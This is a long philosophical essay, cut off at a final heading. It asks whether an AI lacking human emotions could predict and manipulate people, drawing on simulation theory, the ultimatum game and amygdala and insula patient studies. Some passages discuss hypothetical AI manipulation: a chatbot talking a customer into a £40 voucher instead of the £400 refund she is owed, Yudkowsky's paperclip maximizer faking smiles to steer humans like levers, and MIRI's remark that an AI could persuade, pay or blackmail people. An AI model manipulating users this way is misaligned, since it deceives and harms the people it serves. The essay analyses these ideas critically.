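# Would an AI without human emotions predict and control people better or worse?

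## What does the question ask?

People understand one another partly through their own feelings. They start to feel a friend's mood, or guess that a colleague is angry because they would be angry in the same situation. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for more than a century about how much of our knowledge of other minds depends on this. The question now matters in practice because AI systems talk with large numbers of people, and some researchers expect a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Some argue that a system without feelings would misread people and so struggle to influence them. Others argue that a capable system could learn how people work without sharing their feelings, and might manipulate them more freely because it lacked sympathy.

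### One customer, three questions

Suppose a woman's washing machine fails for the second time in a month, and she writes to the retailer's chat service, where an AI system answers. She is entitled to a £400 refund. The retailer would prefer to give her a £40 voucher and has told the system to offer that first. Her messages get shorter, and then she starts typing in capitals. She mentions that she has a baby and no clean clothes. Does the system understand her?

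The question may be about prediction, such as whether the system can tell that she would accept a new machine if it came tomorrow, and that she will go to her bank for the money if anyone asks for the serial number again. Or it may be about influence, which means changing what people believe, feel or do. A well-timed apology, for example, might persuade her to accept the voucher. Influence amounts to control when it works reliably and serves the influencer's own ends. Some people who ask whether the system understands her really want to know whether it cares what happens to her. If it did, the baby and the dirty clothes would be reasons to send the £400, even if she would have settled for less.

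In ordinary life, predicting people, influencing them and caring about them often occur separately. A retailer's analyst may accurately forecast what share of customers will use a voucher without knowing how to raise that share. A scripted apology calms many people even though the person reading it has predicted nothing about any of them. A new clerk can care a great deal and still say the wrong thing.

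Predicting what people will do makes it easier to control them. Some people believe in a much stronger link, from understanding to caring. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a version of this belief, that a smart enough AI would truly understand the pain of others and would then inevitably care about them. Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that building superintelligence would probably kill everyone, reject this argument.

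### Emotion, empathy and sympathy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) lists six components of a typical emotion, using the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. They also fit the customer's anger about her broken washing machine well enough. She sees what has happened as a slight (the evaluative component), her heart beats faster (physiological), the experience feels unpleasant (phenomenological), her jaw tightens (expressive), she wants to hit back (behavioural), and she can think about nothing else (mental).

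Theorists disagree about which of the six parts an emotion must have. One tradition treats the feeling as essential, another the evaluation, and another the motivation, and the encyclopedia describes problem cases for each. Even in people, some emotions lack some of these parts. Regret has no typical facial expression, for example, and a person can fear failure without being conscious of it. A workable definition, based on the parts most theories emphasize, is that an emotion is a state, such as fear or anger, that combines appraisal of a situation, bodily change, feeling and a readiness to act.

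Whether an AI has emotions depends largely on the definition of emotion. If feeling is essential, a system without experience has no emotions, whatever goes on inside it, but if emotions are mainly evaluations or motivations, such a system might still have them.

Suppose a human clerk were at the other end of the chat instead. If he worked out that she was angry, and why, he would be using cognitive empathy, which means working out what another person feels or thinks without necessarily feeling it. His method doesn't matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* explains that the term covers even a bare inference, such as concluding that someone is sad because one knows they have depression and what depression does. The clerk could therefore use cognitive empathy by consulting a chart of complaint types.

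If her anger makes him angry on her behalf, he has affective empathy, which means feeling something like what another person feels because they feel it. By the encyclopedia's definition, he must also be aware that his anger is about her situation. A clerk who becomes irritable after a morning of furious messages, and thinks the irritation is his own, has only caught the feeling, as people catch panic in a crowd. Psychologists call this emotional contagion.

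Sympathy is caring how things go for another person, so that their good or harm moves you to act. The clerk who sends the £400 because she needs it has sympathy, even if he is calm. On some accounts, a detached recognition that she is in need would be enough. He could also share her feelings without having sympathy, since her distress may just make him feel bad and want the chat to end.

Researchers disagree about what empathy involves. In *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) argue that it involves imagining what another person feels without having to feel it. Someone who sees a person hit their thumb with a hammer imagines the pain but isn't in pain. They define concern as a desire that things go well for others for their own sake. A system without feelings could, it seems, have such a desire, though Persson and Savulescu suspect that people would have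 little of it if empathy didn't motivate them. They agree with the psychologist Paul Bloom that cognitive empathy is morally neutral, because good people have it and so do "successful con men, seducers, and torturers", in Bloom's words.

AI researchers use the same words differently, which makes their results easy to misread. *SENSE-7* (2025), a scheme for recording how empathetic people find a chatbot, has a category called affective understanding, which it links to affective empathy. But the category covers whether users think the system recognises their feelings correctly, and under the scheme, it doesn't matter whether the system shares those feelings. By the definitions above, that is cognitive empathy, or the appearance of it. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) gave language models standardised psychological tests and found them strong on cognitive empathy but significantly below human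 participants on affective empathy. (Language models, which most chatbots run on, learn to predict text from a vast body of mostly human writing.) These scores are based on what a model writes, so they are evidence about feeling only if its answers reflect whatever is going on inside it.

*The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) goes further and claims that a language model has no affective machinery at all, rather than a blunted form of it. Whether that is right depends on what counts as affective machinery.

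### Three ways to lack emotions

A system might feel nothing. When the customer swears at it there is no sting, and when she calms down there is no relief.

The AI might also lack functional emotions, meaning internal states that influence behaviour in some of the ways emotions do, whether or not the system feels anything. A clerk threatened with a bad review gets anxious, and the anxiety affects everything he writes for the next ten minutes. An AI may or may not have a state that affects its replies in that way.

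Or the AI might have no innate social drives, such as those that make people want others to like them and mind when others suffer.

The neuroscientist Nicole Rust uses the word "memory" to explain the difference between feeling and function in The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*. Remembering is an experience for a person, but nobody supposes that a laptop experiences anything when its memory stores and retrieves a picture. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) uses "emotion" in a similarly functional sense. It reports functional emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 but does not claim that the model feels anything. If its findings are right, a system can have the function without the feeling, and it is too strong to say that language models have no affective machinery.

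Psychopathy gives a different combination. The word names a pattern of personality traits in humans that includes shallow emotion, little affective empathy or remorse, and manipulativeness. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, takes the popular comparison between AI systems and psychopaths seriously and finds that the likeness has different causes on the two sides. On her account AI systems lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion because they are not sentient, that is, they cannot feel pleasure or pain. Psychopaths are sentient, and could in principle have moral emotions, but pathologically do not. So a psychopath has feelings and falls short on the social side. (Nerantzi's reasoning about AI assumes that emotion requires feeling, which someone who defines emotions by function need not grant.)

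The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is worried about another kind of mind. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), he describes future systems that would learn by reinforcement, somewhat as he thinks brains do. They would have desires about how the future turns out and would search for actions that fulfil them. But they would have no social instincts unless their programmers discovered how to supply them, as evolution did for humans. His argument does not depend on whether the systems feel anything.

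Byrnes treats language models as a special case. They have no innate social drives either, but they learned by imitating people who have them, and he thinks this is why they are not ruthless by default. A system can therefore lack a drive and still behave, much of the time, as if it had it.

Some machines have no feelings, no states resembling emotions such as nerves or ambition, and no interest in people. One example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

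### Better or worse than what?

The AI could be compared with a typical human, such as the clerk, or with the same system with human emotions added. The two comparisons can give opposite answers. A system that has learned from millions of complaints might predict the customer's next message better than the clerk does, but worse than it would if it could also feel anger. Or anger might make its predictions worse; *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* points out that a person's own state routinely makes them less accurate about other people's states. Nobody can fully test the second comparison, because nobody knows how to add a human emotion to a machine. In a narrower experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues artificially strengthened a model's internal representation of an emotion and recorded how its preferences and behaviour changed.

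In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against picturing an AI without human emotions as a human with the emotions taken out. They argue that a rising young chess player who suddenly lost all passion for the game would be crippled, because human players rely partly on passion. Deep Blue had no passion and was not crippled, because its way of playing did not use any. The same caution applies to using a psychopath as a stand-in for a machine, because removing a part from a mind that grew up around it is different from building a mind without that part.

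The meaning of "better" also depends on which of the three questions we are asking. If the system talks the customer into accepting the voucher, it has controlled her very well, but she is £360 worse off.

### The two positions

What one might call the shared-feeling view holds that people know other minds through feelings they have had themselves, so a system without such feelings would misread people and struggle to influence them. The view goes back to the German philosopher Theodor Lipps (1851–1914), who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, made empathy the primary means of knowing other minds. Lipps thought that an observer who sees an angry face tends inwardly to imitate it, and so sees the anger in it. Contemporary writers keep parts of this view. Persson and Savulescu say that people born insensitive to pain cannot empathise with those who suffer it, and Nerantzi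 says that to understand what it means to harm someone, one must know pain from experience. A person could accept both claims and still expect a machine to predict people's every move, so the shared-feeling view must also show that a system that doesn't know what anger is like won't know what angry people do.

The modelling view holds that human emotions are one product of one evolutionary history, and that a capable system can model people without sharing them. It adds that such a system may manipulate people more freely because it has no sympathy to restrain it. *Sympathetic Minds*, an essay of January 2009, argues that humans predict other minds by putting themselves in others' shoes, but that there is no reason to expect the human form of sympathy in an arbitrary AI that picks whichever action best serves its goals. In *Will AIs have human-like emotions?* Yudkowsky and Soares add that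 an AI need not be human-like to be great at imitating humans, and in *Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical* they draw a comparison with aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. They worry that a superintelligence will not care what people want, "not that it won't know".

Much of the disagreement is about how one mind predicts another. One method is simulation, which means putting one's own mind into a similar state and seeing what results. Another is direct modelling, which means predicting a person from data and theory like any other complicated system. A mind without anger can't simulate an angry person, so it would struggle to predict one if simulation is the only practical method. If direct modelling works, the missing emotion may make very little difference.

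A second crux is what emotions are for. A capable AI will probably end up with something like them if they do a job that any mind acting in a complicated world must somehow do, but not necessarily if they solve problems that only social animals have. The same question arises, more narrowly, for empathy. Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that responding to others' emotions as if they were one's own arises by default from how mammalian minds work, so evolution didn't have to produce it for its social benefits. Byrnes disputes this in *Against empathy-by-default*.

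The two sides also often have different kinds of AI in mind. The customer with the washing machine is probably dealing with a language model, which learned from human writing full of complaints and apologies. Yudkowsky, Soares and Byrnes are mostly talking about systems that do not exist yet. Byrnes says that expecting those systems to resemble language models because both are AI is like expecting a frogfish to resemble a human because both are animals.

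## Must a mind feel what people feel in order to predict them?

A clerk who guesses that the woman with the broken washing machine is about to ring her bank may get there by imagining the same week happening to him. He would have rung the bank by now, so she probably will. The argument that a system without anger couldn't predict her goes like this:

1. A human brain is too complicated for anyone to predict from scratch, by watching people and building up a theory.
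2. People predict one another anyway, because each of them has a brain much like everyone else's and can put it into a state like the other person's to see what it does.
3. A mind without anything like human emotions can't put itself into those states.
4. So it can't predict what people will do when emotions move them.

Step 4 follows only if there is no other method, and step 1 may depend on who is predicting. An AI system might learn from the records of hundreds of millions of people, far more than a psychologist could observe in a forty-year career.

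### Simulation theory and its rival

Philosophers have argued about step 2 since 1986, when Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a paper setting out what became known as simulation theory. Alvin Goldman soon joined them and did much to make it prominent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates the idea with chess. A player can predict her opponent's next move without any general knowledge of how people think. She imagines having the opponent's position and aims, decides what she would do, and predicts that the opponent will do the same.

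The rival view is called "theory-theory". In *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, Stich and Nichols define it as the view that people predict behaviour using a stored body of information about how minds work. This might include the fact that someone who wants a thing, and believes an action will get it, will usually take that action. People use most of this information without being able to state it. Stich and Nichols compare the two views to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamics, or build a model of the plane and test it. Simulation theorists think people predict each other in the second way, using their own minds as the model.

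Goldman's account of disgust is among the most exact versions of the shared-feeling view. Lisa sees John's disgusted face, and the sight produces a kind of disgust in her. She notices the state, classifies it as disgust, and judges that John is disgusted. If Lisa couldn't feel disgust, she would fail at the first step. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, thinks the noticing and classifying are unnecessary, but he also thinks observers use their own emotions. If someone looks frightened and we can't tell why, we look around for something frightening, and he thinks we find it by using our own system for generating emotions. A mind without such a system would need to have learned what frightens people.

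Even if simulation theory is entirely right about humans, it doesn't settle whether an AI without emotions could learn to predict people well enough. In the philosophers' strict sense, one mental state simulates another only if it resembles the other and comes from reusing the same kind of mechanism. The encyclopedia describes an imaginary woman called Rosanna the Super-Reasoner, who visualises a banana by reasoning from her detailed knowledge of how vision works, without using her visual system. Her image isn't a simulation, but it could still be accurate. An AI that predicted anger from data alone would be like Rosanna. Simulation theorists say that people don't work this way, but that doesn't rule out an AI that does.

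The philosopher Daniel Dennett questioned whether we can predict people by pretending to be them without relying on a theory of how they work. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he'll do when the wind blows, what comes to mind depends on his knowledge of physics, and he saw no reason why pretending to be another person should be different. Heal and Goldman replied that people resemble one another in the relevant ways, so someone simulating another person can let a similar process run in their own mind, while someone simulating a bridge needs a theory. If they are right, an AI built very differently from us has to predict us by theory, but how good that theory could be remains open. Engineers predict bridges well without resembling them, although people are much more complicated.

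Gordon argues that brains simulate other people because doing so saves resources. A system that needs to predict others like itself can use itself as a stand-in, rather than acquire and store a theory of how they work. He compares this to video compression, which treats each frame as a copy of the one before and records only what has changed. People likewise start by assuming that others live in the same world of facts and threats as they do, and correct for differences when they notice them. *Empathic inference*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, also says that using one's own brain takes far fewer resources than modelling a brain as a physical system. This saving explains why evolution might have favoured simulation in an animal with little energy to spare, but an AI running in a data centre is not under the same energy limits.

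Predicting people by imagining yourself in their place also produces errors. People tend to attribute their own thoughts and feelings to others, because setting aside one's own state takes effort. Someone who knows a fact, for instance, tends to assume that others know it too. Gordon thinks the method suited small, close-knit groups and needs extensive correction when people deal with distant cultures. In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, the psychologist Nicholas Epley says his research suggests that putting yourself in someone else's shoes does "little or nothing" for accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* describes work by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who found that in some circumstances people mispredict even their own behaviour and make up explanations for it. Someone who mispredicts her own reaction will presumably mispredict her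 neighbour's too if she uses the same method.

Heal restricts simulation further, to cases where one thought leads to another for a reason. If you know that someone wants sushi and believes that a particular restaurant delivers it, you can work out whom they'll call. But to predict how a drug will affect them, you need information about the drug. Anger seems to belong partly in each category. The customer's demand for her money follows from her reasons, so a clerk can reconstruct it. If anger also makes her misread a fair offer as another trick, that may be more like the effect of a drug, and the clerk might predict it better by knowing how anger affects people.

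Most philosophers and psychologists now think that people use both theory and simulation to predict each other, though they haven't established how much each contributes. Goldman thinks the best evidence for simulation comes from patients who have lost an emotion and also struggle to recognise it in other people's faces. Ordinary predictions are harder to use as evidence, because both accounts fit them. For instance, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum have worked out mathematically how an observer could use a theory of rational planning to infer someone's goals from their actions. Gordon points out that the three researchers acknowledge the data would also fit an observer who reused his or her own planning system. A computer can do the theory-based calculation without having any plans.

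### Yudkowsky's "Sympathetic Minds"

One of the bluntest statements of steps 1 and 2 comes from someone who rejects the conclusion. In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky says that if people tried to understand brains the way they understand gravity or cars, they wouldn't come up with good hypotheses within a human lifetime. They succeed because they happen to own something amazingly similar to the thing they want to predict. He calls this empathy, and he connects it with mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. (Their role is in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that mirroring goes along with understanding an action, but nobody has shown that it produces the understanding. Yudkowsky's argument about AI doesn't need it to.)

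Sympathy, in the essay, adds to this by making us smile when others smile and hurt when they hurt. Yudkowsky tentatively suggests how it evolved. Animals spread their genes by helping relatives, and gained favours in return by helping allies. Evolution could have supplied a separate urge for each kind of help, as it has with vampire bats, which donate blood to one another. But the mirroring machinery already existed, and an animal that winces when its friends wince will help them in many ways. If he is right, humans use some of the same machinery to predict each other and to care about each other, which may be why the two seem to us to belong together.

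He sees no reason for an AI to work the same way. A person in a dark room can't temporarily use their visual cortex for hearing, but a computer can close one program and give its resources to another. So an AI wouldn't have to make itself angry to predict an angry human, he argues. It could build a separate model of the human, using different algorithms if those worked better, and keep the model's contents separate from its own thinking.

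Yudkowsky then imagines a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that always takes the action it expects to produce the most paperclips. It isn't yet powerful enough to ignore people, so it models how they are likely to react to stimuli and does whatever will make them favour it later. It might display a smile when it makes a paperclip, without being happy about it, because the smile helps it manipulate humans who think of it as a friend. It isn't hostile to them either, and Yudkowsky warns against picturing how you'd look at an enemy. He suggests picturing how you'd look at a useful machine with levers on it, something like a woodsaw. Some levers make the machine produce coins and others might make it fire a bullet, and because it has an internal state, you have to pull them in the right order.

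A system with this attitude could be very polite to the washing-machine customer. It would take her baby into account because people with babies need clean clothes quickly and may settle for less. Yudkowsky similarly argues that aliens without sympathy might trade with us, and even keep treaties for fear of reprisals, but would never be our friends.

The essay makes a good case that simulating other minds with one's own is not the only conceivable way to predict them, but it does much less to show that the alternative is practical. Yudkowsky grants that humans couldn't find a good theory of the brain from scratch, and then describes another mind as, for an AI, "a hypothesis like any other hypothesis, just a little bigger". The AI would still have to find that hypothesis. More computing power or data might make that possible, but the essay doesn't argue for either.

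If the separate model is detailed enough to contain something that narrows attention, makes insults stand out and favours retaliation, as anger does, then the system contains a functional emotion, even if that emotion has no influence on the system's own goals. Defenders of the four-step argument could say this partly supports them, because something in the system has to function as anger does, but it would be little comfort to the people being controlled.

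### Cats, emus and computation

In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on his site Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski says that people who worry about superintelligence assume anything smart enough can emulate a less intelligent being, however different their mental architectures. He suspects they are reasoning by analogy with computers, since a fast computer can emulate a slower one of a different design. He sees no good reason to believe the same is true of minds.

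Cegłowski illustrates this doubt with the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. Hawking could study feline behaviour for his whole career and still not persuade the cat to get in. His disability was only part of the problem, because Albert Einstein, whom Cegłowski describes as burly, would have had to use force, and the cat might have fought him well. Cegłowski says groups do no better, and gives the example of Australian troops who set out to massacre emus with machine guns in the 1930s. The emus scattered and the troops failed.

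These examples are mostly about influence. Hawking might correctly predict that the cat will run under the bed and still not get it into the carrier. Only one of Cegłowski's remarks on the cats is about prediction. He says that with a big enough gap in intelligence, there is no guarantee that an entity could "think like a human", any more than we can "think like a cat".

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* that an AI with an internet connection wouldn't need a body, because it could hire someone to catch the cat. Force isn't necessary with cats if you have time for operant conditioning, which means rewarding an animal step by step for doing what you want. More importantly, humans, unlike cats, act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so a speaker can persuade, pay or blackmail us using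 only words. On the emus, MIRI argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. For example, people once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control.

This is a good answer about influence. An AI can use language to reach people, which Hawking couldn't do with his cat, and if people respond to reasons and money, a persuader may not need a very detailed picture of their inner lives. But MIRI doesn't really answer the doubt about emulation. It mentions that Hawking isn't very good at predicting cats when it summarizes the cat argument, then replies with points about bodies, jobs and persuasion, and leaves open whether a mind can accurately model one built quite differently. The best hint of an answer is the remark about conditioning. Animal trainers don't know what it is like to be a cat, but they get results from what they have learned about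 how cats respond to rewards, which is a fairly crude kind of direct modelling.

The anarchist writer William Gillis raises the same doubt using computer science in *No, no, no. What if we're not doomed that way?* Gillis complains that thought experiments about AI often seem to assume that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists doubt this. If it is false, Gillis argues, even a superintelligence will have to model people with approximate probabilities, barring some unknown and incredibly dense form of computing. Gillis also argues that humans are full of feedback, that their behaviour makes sense only to someone who can trace how they map the world, and that predictions can "work great until the edge case arrives". Gillis adds that a superintelligent Stalin couldn't perfectly satisfy the desires of billions of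 people either, and that understanding us might change the AI's own values. This last suggestion concerns the AI's motives, and a predictor that kept its model of us separate, as Yudkowsky proposes, might avoid the change.

Gillis is surely right that no mind will predict people perfectly. But the appeal to P and NP is weaker than it looks, because nobody has shown that predicting a person is one of these hard problems, and many problems that are hard to solve exactly have good approximate solutions. Limits on computation also apply to human brains, so the clerk is only approximating the customer too. Gillis therefore gives us a reason to doubt that an AI could foresee everything, but not much reason to think that a person would foresee more than an AI.

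### Ten dollars to divide

The ultimatum game shows how lacking an emotion can make predictions worse, and how far data can make up for it. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, say $10. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

Real people often refuse unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Sanfey and colleagues (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, note that responders in earlier experiments refused offers of around 20% about half the time, and often said the unfairness made them angry. The researchers scanned the brains of 19 responders. All of them accepted even splits, but acceptance fell as offers became less fair. Unfair offers increased activity in the anterior insula, a region that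 other researchers have linked to anger and disgust, and people with more of this activity refused more of the unfair offers. An insula scan doesn't measure anger directly, but together with what players say, it suggests that emotion has a lot to do with the refusals.

Now take two proposers without any such emotion. One predicts people by projection. It wouldn't mind a low offer, so it assumes that nobody else would, and if it has to offer whole dollars it offers $1 and expects to keep $9. The other has learned how often people accept each offer. *Moral Emotions and Social Economic Games in Paranoia* gives acceptance rates for seven offers between 10% and 50%. If *p* is the acceptance rate for an offer of *x* dollars, the proposer earns (10 − *x*) × *p* on average:

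| Offer | Responders who accept | Proposer keeps | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 27.34% | $9.00 | $2.46 |
| $2.00 | 38.20% | $8.00 | $3.06 |
| $2.50 | 44.76% | $7.50 | $3.36 |
| $3.00 | 58.24% | $7.00 | $4.08 |
| $3.50 | 60.21% | $6.50 | $3.91 |
| $4.00 | 81.27% | $6.00 | $4.88 |
| $5.00 | 98.88% | $5.00 | $4.94 |

The proposer that learned from data offers $5 and earns $4.94 a game. The one that assumes people share its indifference offers $1 and earns $2.46, about half as much. The acceptance rates are averages over games in which the two players had contributed differently to the pot, which also affected how often people accepted. The seven-cent difference in earnings between offering $4 and $5 is too small to rely on, but both offers earn much more than an offer of $1.

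Lacking human emotions hurts a predictor that assumes people react as it would, but it needn't hurt one that predicts them in some other way. The successful proposer in the ultimatum game doesn't know what an insult feels like, and may not even have the concept. It offers half because that earns it the most money, not out of fairness.

A person with human emotions can still make a bad offer. Imagine a woman who would be annoyed by a $2 offer but would accept it. If she assumes other people are like her, she'll offer $2 and earn $3.06 on average. She understands the anger but underestimates how many people will refuse the offer because of it.

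### When past data mislead

The table works only while responders behave like the people whose choices it records. When Sanfey and colleagues' participants knew they were playing against a computer, they refused offers of $1 and $2 significantly less often than when the same offers came from a human. A proposer that had learned only from games between humans would therefore overestimate how many people would refuse a machine's low offers. A person might guess this without any data, by imagining both offers and noticing that the machine's would upset them less.

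A change of population can make predictions far less accurate than that. 1cademy's *Responder Acceptance Rates in the Kenyan/US Ultimatum Game*, a study note on an economics textbook, compares American students with Kenyan farmers. Everyone in both groups accepted an even split, but 58% of the students accepted an offer of 10%, compared with 2% of the farmers.

Suppose a proposer knows only the students' acceptance rates for those two offers. Offering $1 earns 0.58 × $9, or $5.22, on average, and offering $5 earns $5, so it chooses $1. When it makes that offer to the farmers, it earns an average of 0.02 × $9, or 18 cents. The proposer that assumes others share its indifference also offers $1 and earns the same amount, so knowing the students' rates gives no advantage in this case. An offer of $4, which 89% of the farmers accepted, would have earned an average of $5.34.

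The farmers themselves did well. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, from the same textbook, reports that half of the Kenyan proposers offered 40%, while only 5% of the American proposers did. The farmers' offers would fit with their having consulted their own sense of what counts as an insult, but they may also have learned from experience what their neighbours would accept, or just wanted to be fair. An American student who consulted his own feelings would probably have done badly among the farmers, because he gets angry at different offers.

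Simulation has a clearer advantage when the people are familiar and the situation is new. Suppose a proposer offers the full $5 and attaches a note saying that the responder obviously needs the money more. If, for illustration, half of the responders now refuse, average earnings fall to $2.50. The learned table still gives $4.94, because nobody in the study attached a note. Most people can tell that the note is a bad idea by imagining receiving it. A direct modeller can get this right only if it has learned something more general, such as how people respond to condescension, and can recognize the note as condescending.

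A predictor may also get the chance to learn from its mistakes. If the students' rates applied to the farmers, the probability of five $1 offers in a row being refused would be 0.42⁵, or about 1.3%. After five such refusals, the proposer would have good reason to revise its prediction, having given up about $26 compared with offering $4 throughout. That is a small loss if it will play a thousand games, but learning from mistakes may not help at all in a single important negotiation.

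### Data, computation and new situations

A proposer that felt nothing doubled its earnings by using the seven numbers in the table. This is a problem for the argument that people are unpredictable because they are complex, since predicting how often people refuse an offer doesn't require a model of anybody's brain. Prediction gets harder as the question gets more specific. For example, you can't tell from an average whether a particular responder who has just had a parking ticket will accept $3.

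More data would help with that, and a machine can have much more than a person can. Cegłowski also points to how long children take to become intelligent. MIRI replies that a doctor who sees twenty patients a day for twenty years will see about 100,000, and that Britain's National Health Service sees roughly that many every 3.6 hours. A system that learned from one year of the service's records would have the equivalent of fifty thousand years of medical experience. A system might likewise learn from far more customer complaints than a person could, but the retailer's records may contain very little of the history of the customer with the washing machine.

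People simulate others partly because a theory of human behavior would take a lot of memory and computation, and a machine with more of both can use more of the theory. How much it needs depends on how precise its predictions must be. Gillis's limits seriously hinder predicting every word a person will say over the next hour, but they hardly matter for deciding whether to offer someone $1 or $5.

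The strongest argument that a mind needs human emotions to predict people comes from new situations. Simulation can work without any collected data if the other person is enough like the predictor. Direct modelling can work even on people quite unlike the predictor, but only after it has learned something relevant about them. A mind without emotions will therefore be at its worst when it knows little about the person, the circumstances have no close precedent, and it gets only one try. The size of this disadvantage depends on how often situations are new in ways that matter for prediction. Such situations may be rare for a system that has learned from enough human lives, since most insults, for example, may resemble one it has already seen.

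## How well do people read feelings they do not share?

Some people lack a feeling that almost everyone around them has. A woman known to researchers as SM seems to feel very little fear because a disease destroyed part of her brain, and a few people are born unable to feel pain. They have an affective gap, a difference between a predictor's emotions and those of the people it predicts. If a mind has to enter a state to recognise it in others, SM should read other people's joy normally but their fear poorly.

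### Missing fear and missing disgust

The patient SM has Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition that destroyed both of her amygdalae, structures deep in the brain. In 1994 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues asked her to rate how strongly photographed faces expressed various emotions. They gave the same task to people without brain damage and to other patients, including some who had lost only one amygdala. SM rated the frightened faces abnormally. She also had some trouble with angry and surprised faces, but little with happy ones.

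She had trouble with fearful faces, but Adolphs, Tranel and colleagues found in *Fear and the Human Amygdala* that her verbal knowledge of fear was relatively unaffected. She knows which situations frighten people and can describe how frightened people behave. When researchers asked her to draw fear, she couldn't draw the face but could draw someone cowering with their hair on end.

The best-known case of impaired disgust is NK, a 25-year-old man who had a stroke that damaged his left insula, a region involved in taste and nausea, and some neighbouring structures. Andrew Calder and colleagues (2000) compared him with 20 adults without brain injuries, as Bower reports in *Man's brain incurs disgusting loss*. NK had average intelligence and good vision and hearing. He recognised most emotions well, but he had trouble recognising disgust in both faces and voices. On questionnaires about his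 own feelings, he scored normally for fear and anger but significantly lower than other people for disgust.

In 2005 the philosophers Alvin Goldman and Chandra Sripada used cases like these to argue for simulation theory. They found that for fear, disgust and anger, trouble having the emotion went along with trouble recognising it in faces, as the theory predicts. If Lisa recognises John's disgust by having a little disgust herself, damage to her disgust system should affect both abilities. If she relies on stored information about wrinkled noses instead, she could lose the feeling and still recognise disgust. Finding the same pairing for three emotions also makes it harder to believe that the injuries just happened to hit two neighbouring systems at once.

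The argument is about how people normally read faces, and it supports few conclusions beyond that. SM could have said that a man chased by a dog would be afraid and would probably run. Patients who can't recognise disgust in faces can usually give plausible examples of what disgusts people. So even if Goldman and Sripada are right, these patients lack one source of evidence about other people's feelings but still have much of the knowledge they need to predict what people do.

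### SM looks at the eyes

A simpler explanation of SM's trouble with faces is that she didn't look at the eyes unless told to. In *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage*, Adolphs, Gosselin and colleagues (2005) showed her a frightened or a happy face about 3,000 times, with all but small patches covered. From her right and wrong answers, they worked out which parts of the face she was using. Ten people without brain damage identified fear largely from the eyes. SM used the mouth as much as they did but hardly used the eyes, and when she looked at whole faces, her gaze didn't go to the eyes on its own. When the researchers told her to look at the eyes, her recognition of fear became "entirely normal".

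Telling someone where to look doesn't give them a missing emotion, so the instruction shouldn't have helped SM if she had failed because she couldn't produce fear in herself and notice it. It did help, so she seems to have been able to identify fear all along, given the right information. The pairing that Goldman and Sripada noticed could then have a different cause, at least for fear. Perhaps the amygdala helps to produce fear and also directs attention to things that might matter, such as other people's eyes. Losing it would then cause both problems, without one causing the other.

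A simulation theorist can reply that SM isn't entirely without fear. *How do Faces Influence Behavior?*, a review of how people respond to faces, notes that she felt panic when researchers had her breathe air with extra carbon dioxide. Maybe she used what fear she has once she was looking in the right place. I don't think anyone has ruled this out, and it makes SM a worse test case for both sides.

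SM also needed constant reminders to look at the eyes, and without them she stopped, according to BioEd Online's *terror shows only eyes*. In people, then, an emotional system may help by picking out what deserves attention, even if recognising fear doesn't depend on feeling it. A machine would need another way to learn which details matter, and a large number of labelled faces might be enough.

Bastiaansen, Thioux and Keysers (2009), in *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*, count half of the reported patients with amygdala damage as recognising fear normally. They add that SM recognises fear normally from voices or posture. All three think that people simulate each other's emotions, so they had no obvious reason to play this evidence down.

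The evidence on disgust has held up better, though it is mixed. Bastiaansen and colleagues describe two patients with damage around the insula who can't feel disgust and are bad at recognising it. *Disgust and Huntington's disease* compared 14 people who had Huntington's, an inherited brain disease, with 14 healthy people of similar age and education. The patients had trouble with disgust in voices, pictures and smells. They also knew less about what causes disgust, a greater loss of knowledge than SM seems to have had for fear. This is the best evidence here that losing a feeling can cause a loss of knowledge about it, but Huntington's damages the brain widely, so it may have caused the two losses separately.

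Results from stroke patients are less consistent. *Dynamical predictions of insular hubs for social cognition* mentions a patient with a damaged right insula who could still both feel and recognise disgust. The case is consistent with the two abilities going together, but it suggests that people can have both without an intact right insula. *Impaired Emotion Recognition after Left Hemispheric Stroke* describes a patient with an insular stroke who was only slightly slower than normal. Another patient in the same paper, whose stroke cut the connections between the insula and the frontal cortex, was bad at recognising every negative emotion. Holtmann, Bruchmann and colleagues (2020), in *Lateralized Deficits of Disgust Processing After Insula-Basal Ganglia Damage*, call the single-case findings "rather disparate" and argue for comparing groups of patients instead.

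### People who have never felt pain

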